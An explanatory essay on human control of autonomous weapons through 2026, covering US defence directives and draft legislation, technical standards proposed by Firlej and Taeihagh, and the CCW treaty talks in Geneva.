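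In June President Trump directed the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). In October Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and by 2 December a memo had set deadlines for finalising it (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). These measures appear to concern organisation and speed more than the standard of human judgment. They may still affect how officials apply that standard, because pressure to move quickly gives officials more reason to call a need urgent.

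Most of the article's argument therefore still applies, except its claim that a waiver leaves only the weapons review in place. The directive does not define appropriate judgment or tell operators when to intervene, and no test can cover everything a learning weapon might do. Officials can still waive the senior review for an "urgent military need", which remains undefined.

Congress may change more than the Department has. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence act that would put the requirement of appropriate human judgment into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would also:

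- require systems that operators can supervise and stop, with a fail-safe that allows manual control;
- require records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets;
- turn the senior review into a legal requirement and specify criteria for testing;
- create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses;
- forbid the use of autonomy and AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

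The House passed its own version of the act in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong safeguards. So the act had apparently not become law by then, and the committee's wording may not survive.

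If the act becomes law with a duty to let operators stop a weapon, the human override will have a much firmer basis than the 2012 directive gave it. Read strictly, that duty would rule out Horowitz's missile, which nobody can call back after launch, unless the final text made an exception. The Deputy Secretary could waive the senior review only as far as the act allowed.

The committee also wants the Department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, so the draft is not an attempt to hold them back. The draft's tests would depend on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

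## Technical standards or a treaty

The US directive leaves "appropriate" human judgment undefined, and the Department that issued it can relax it. Firlej and Taeihagh would supply the missing detail through technical standards. They want regulators to spend less effort on defining autonomy and more on the points where the human role is changing, such as when an operator has to take over from a machine. The Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and nearly a hundred governments want binding international law.

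### What the standards would cover

The proposal takes up only the last pages of the article and treats cars and weapons together. For indirect control, Firlej and Taeihagh want common procedures for measuring, testing and certifying what a system can do, particularly when something fails. They point to a standard on fail-safe design that the IEEE, an international association of engineers, was developing at the time. They also want a programme to certify the ethics of AI systems, covering transparency, accountability and algorithmic bias.

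For direct control they name three subjects:

- the qualifications of operators and supervisors;
- the manual override, including good practice in using it;
- the communication links between the person and the machine.

They found that standards bodies had paid less attention to these subjects than to software engineering. This matters for weapons because the 2012 directive did not specify when operators should step in.

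Their most useful suggestion concerns how people and machines work together, which they call non-technical interoperability. An operator's power to intervene depends on what the system shows and how quickly it responds. The operator of Weapon B, for example, had less time to stop an attack than it took to understand the display. The override button might work and the display might be readable when each is tested alone, so only a test of both together would show that the operator cannot use the veto in time.

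The article lists subjects for standards but gives no thresholds, such as a minimum time for a veto. A standard's scope also matters, as one of the article's transport examples shows. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for conventional cars, covers hazards caused by hardware or software malfunctions but not flaws in the design of an algorithm. A weapon could pass a test of that kind and still mistake a bulldozer for a tank, because every part would be working as designed.

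### Reasons for standards and the problem of definitions

Firlej and Taeihagh prefer standards partly because legal rules are the most rigid kind of norm, while technology keeps changing. This is a fair point about testing, because a rule written for software that engineers freeze before delivery would fit badly once weapons learned in the field. But flexible norms are not always revised quickly. The Department of Defense could have changed its directive at any time, but took more than ten years to reissue it.

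Their other reason is that common standards help governments and companies coordinate, at home and in world markets. A 2019 executive order had already called for the United States to lead work on international AI standards. The coordination argument is stronger for cars than for weapons, because carmakers sell in one another's markets and gain from shared requirements. Allied armies that fight together may gain too, but rival armies have much less to gain from sharing a test method.

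The article also doesn't specify who would write standards for weapons. It names the IEEE and a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It also recommends that the US departments clarify their position on such standards and speed up work on those that don't yet exist. The Pentagon might therefore help write the standards or only use them.

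Firlej and Taeihagh also warn that AI standards lack a shared vocabulary. Work on big data produced agreed terms on which later standards could build. New AI standards were appearing without such terms, so they might be incompatible and do little to reduce risk. This could happen with "in the loop", which has two meanings in the article. One body could certify that a weapon has a person "in the loop" because someone operates it continuously, while another could certify the same because someone approves each target the machine proposes.

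This warning is in some tension with the wish to get away from definitions. The tension eases if the shared terms describe things a tester can observe, such as how long an override takes. Other terms depend on political decisions. Defining a failure of a targeting system, for example, requires first deciding what the system may lawfully attack, and engineers have no authority to decide that.

### The case for a treaty

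Supporters of a treaty want states to make that decision together. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) cites growing reports that forces are already using autonomous weapons, and lists legal, ethical, accountability and security concerns. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate warned at a meeting in September 2026 that without shared law, states would develop many national approaches and interpretations. These could undermine the application of international law, the delegate said.

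In a working paper for the last expert session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommended two additions to the text under discussion: a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and a rule restricting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives "by nature", such as tanks. A farmhouse becomes a military objective only through its use, for instance when soldiers fire from it, and a machine would have to understand the situation to know that the soldiers had left.

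No technical standard could replace either proposal. A test can measure how reliably an autonomous weapon distinguishes soldiers from civilians, but the Red Cross wants to prohibit the use of these weapons against people regardless of their test results.

### The Geneva talks to the end of 2026

In 2023 the parties to the CCW told the Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This mandate left open whether the instrument would be a treaty, so the group had to agree on its contents without knowing whether they would be legally binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024, and delegates revised it at formal meetings over the next two years.

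Support for negotiations grew quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. The UN General Assembly then called on the convention's parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiation". By September 2026, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour, 70 of them among the convention's 128 parties. That is about 55 per cent of the parties, but they make such decisions by consensus, so a few opponents can hold up negotiations.

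#### The draft and the final elements

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, describes a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. This includes weapons for which a person set the target's parameters beforehand. Like the US definition, the description is based on functions, so the states avoided the dispute over autonomy that worried Firlej and Taeihagh. The draft still allows for later changes and for the exclusion of some types of system.

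The draft prohibits the use of weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, including those whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It then lists measures that states "should" take. Among other things, they should:

- limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time learning;
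- ensure that the weapon can be deactivated in time, or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself;
- test it, including in realistic simulations;
- train the people responsible for it and give them interfaces they can understand.

The deactivation clause does not require a human override. A missile that disabled itself after ten minutes could satisfy it even if nobody could recall the missile before then. The learning clause is stricter than anything the article proposes. Firlej and Taeihagh want better tests for software that changes in use, while the draft would bar certain changes unless a person is involved.

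Much of the list covers the same subjects as the article: testing, operators, overrides and the link between person and machine. This overlap is not evidence that the article influenced the diplomats, since the draft cites no scholarship and the 2012 directive had already covered several of these subjects.

The group agreed on its final elements on the night of 4 September 2026, and Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) confirmed that all 128 parties had accepted them. According to Human Rights Watch, the final text still describes the weapons, affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, and restricts weapons that cannot comply. But Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version drops references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and refers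 only to international humanitarian law, where earlier versions covered international law as a whole. It also omits predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

These cuts affect the choice between standards and a treaty. Reliability and predictability are what Firlej and Taeihagh mean by indirect control, and explainability and traceability are close to the transparency and accountability they want to certify. If a future instrument keeps to the September text, it will cover the design of weapons in less detail than their use, and national rules or technical standards will have to cover much of what it leaves out.

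#### The review conference

The expert group asked the convention's November review conference to endorse the elements and decide how the work should continue. At the preparatory meeting, Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Its delegate accepted that human control matters but wanted to let each state decide its forms and methods. Austria said that another mandate merely to deliberate would solve nothing. The United Kingdom and China wanted a new mandate that all parties could accept, but neither called for a treaty.

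Turkey objected to a binding instrument, even as an eventual result. Another United Nations transcript records its view that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. So governments that accepted the same wording in September disagreed about whether it had changed anything.

In Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, the Geneva funding group Lex International lists the United States, Russia, India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations, and Brazil, Ireland and Norway as the leaders of the effort to start them. Midway through the November conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That figure is probably not directly comparable with September's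 76, which was the number of states that supported moving to negotiations.

The conference ended early on 21 November, and its participants describe the result very differently. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, welcomed a mandate to begin drafting an instrument to regulate the use of these weapons. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces that statement beside a Swiss news report that the parties could not agree to negotiate a binding ban, with the United States among those opposed. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

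The parties most likely agreed to draft an instrument but left its legal force open, which would make these accounts consistent. Autonomous weapons have been on the CCW's agenda for more than twelve years, and the drafting process now under way may end in a treaty, a voluntary code or no agreement.

### Whether standards and a treaty are compatible

The strongest objection to relying on standards is that the military they are meant to restrain can set them aside. The Department could copy the directive's waiver for urgent cases into any standard it adopted, and those are the cases in which commanders will be most tempted to deploy a weapon that has not passed its tests. Firlej and Taeihagh criticise the waiver, but their proposal would not prevent another one.

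They could answer that a standard, as they define it, needs consensus and the approval of a recognised body, so a rule the Pentagon writes for itself would not qualify. An outside body would be harder to pressure into lowering the requirements, but it could not make the Pentagon follow them. According to the article, the US government did not require carmakers to use ISO 26262. An army would be at least as free to ignore a voluntary standard for weapons.

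A treaty would bind the states that joined it, and no deputy secretary could suspend it for an urgent need unless the text allowed that. But it would need technical content too. Under the draft, people should be able to deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner". One army might interpret this as five seconds and another as ten minutes, and both could claim to comply. "Realistic" simulations and "understandable" interfaces are similarly open to interpretation. Without agreed ways to measure such things, states could have almost as much freedom under a treaty as US officials have in interpreting the word "appropriate".

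A treaty based on the GGE on LAWS's December draft would not bring in outside inspectors either. The draft encourages states to share how they conduct legal reviews, but only voluntarily and with allowance for national security and commercial secrets. It requires each state to have "internal mechanisms" for investigating possible violations. Other governments could complain if a state breached the treaty, which they cannot do when the Pentagon departs from its own directive. But they would often lack the evidence to prove a breach.

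Standards and a treaty are therefore compatible, and each makes up for a weakness in the other. The article gives the example of driverless cars, which some US states require manufacturers to build to applicable industry standards. The law creates the obligation, and engineers can revise the details without waiting for the legislature. A treaty could similarly require its parties to test overrides and leave the test method to a technical body. Brazil evidently sees no conflict, since it leads the push for negotiations and in 2025 submitted a working paper on an IEEE standard as a building block. The paper appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

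The combination fails if governments offer standards as a reason not to have a treaty. Russia's position comes close to this, because it would let every state choose its own form of control, leaving no common law or common tests. Certification also needs independent assessors. Firlej and Taeihagh call them essential for cars but do not demand them for weapons, where secrecy makes outside assessment much harder to arrange.

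Work on test methods can proceed before diplomats reach an agreement, because a treaty, a voluntary code and the Pentagon's directive would all require a way to establish whether an operator can understand what a weapon is doing and stop it in time.
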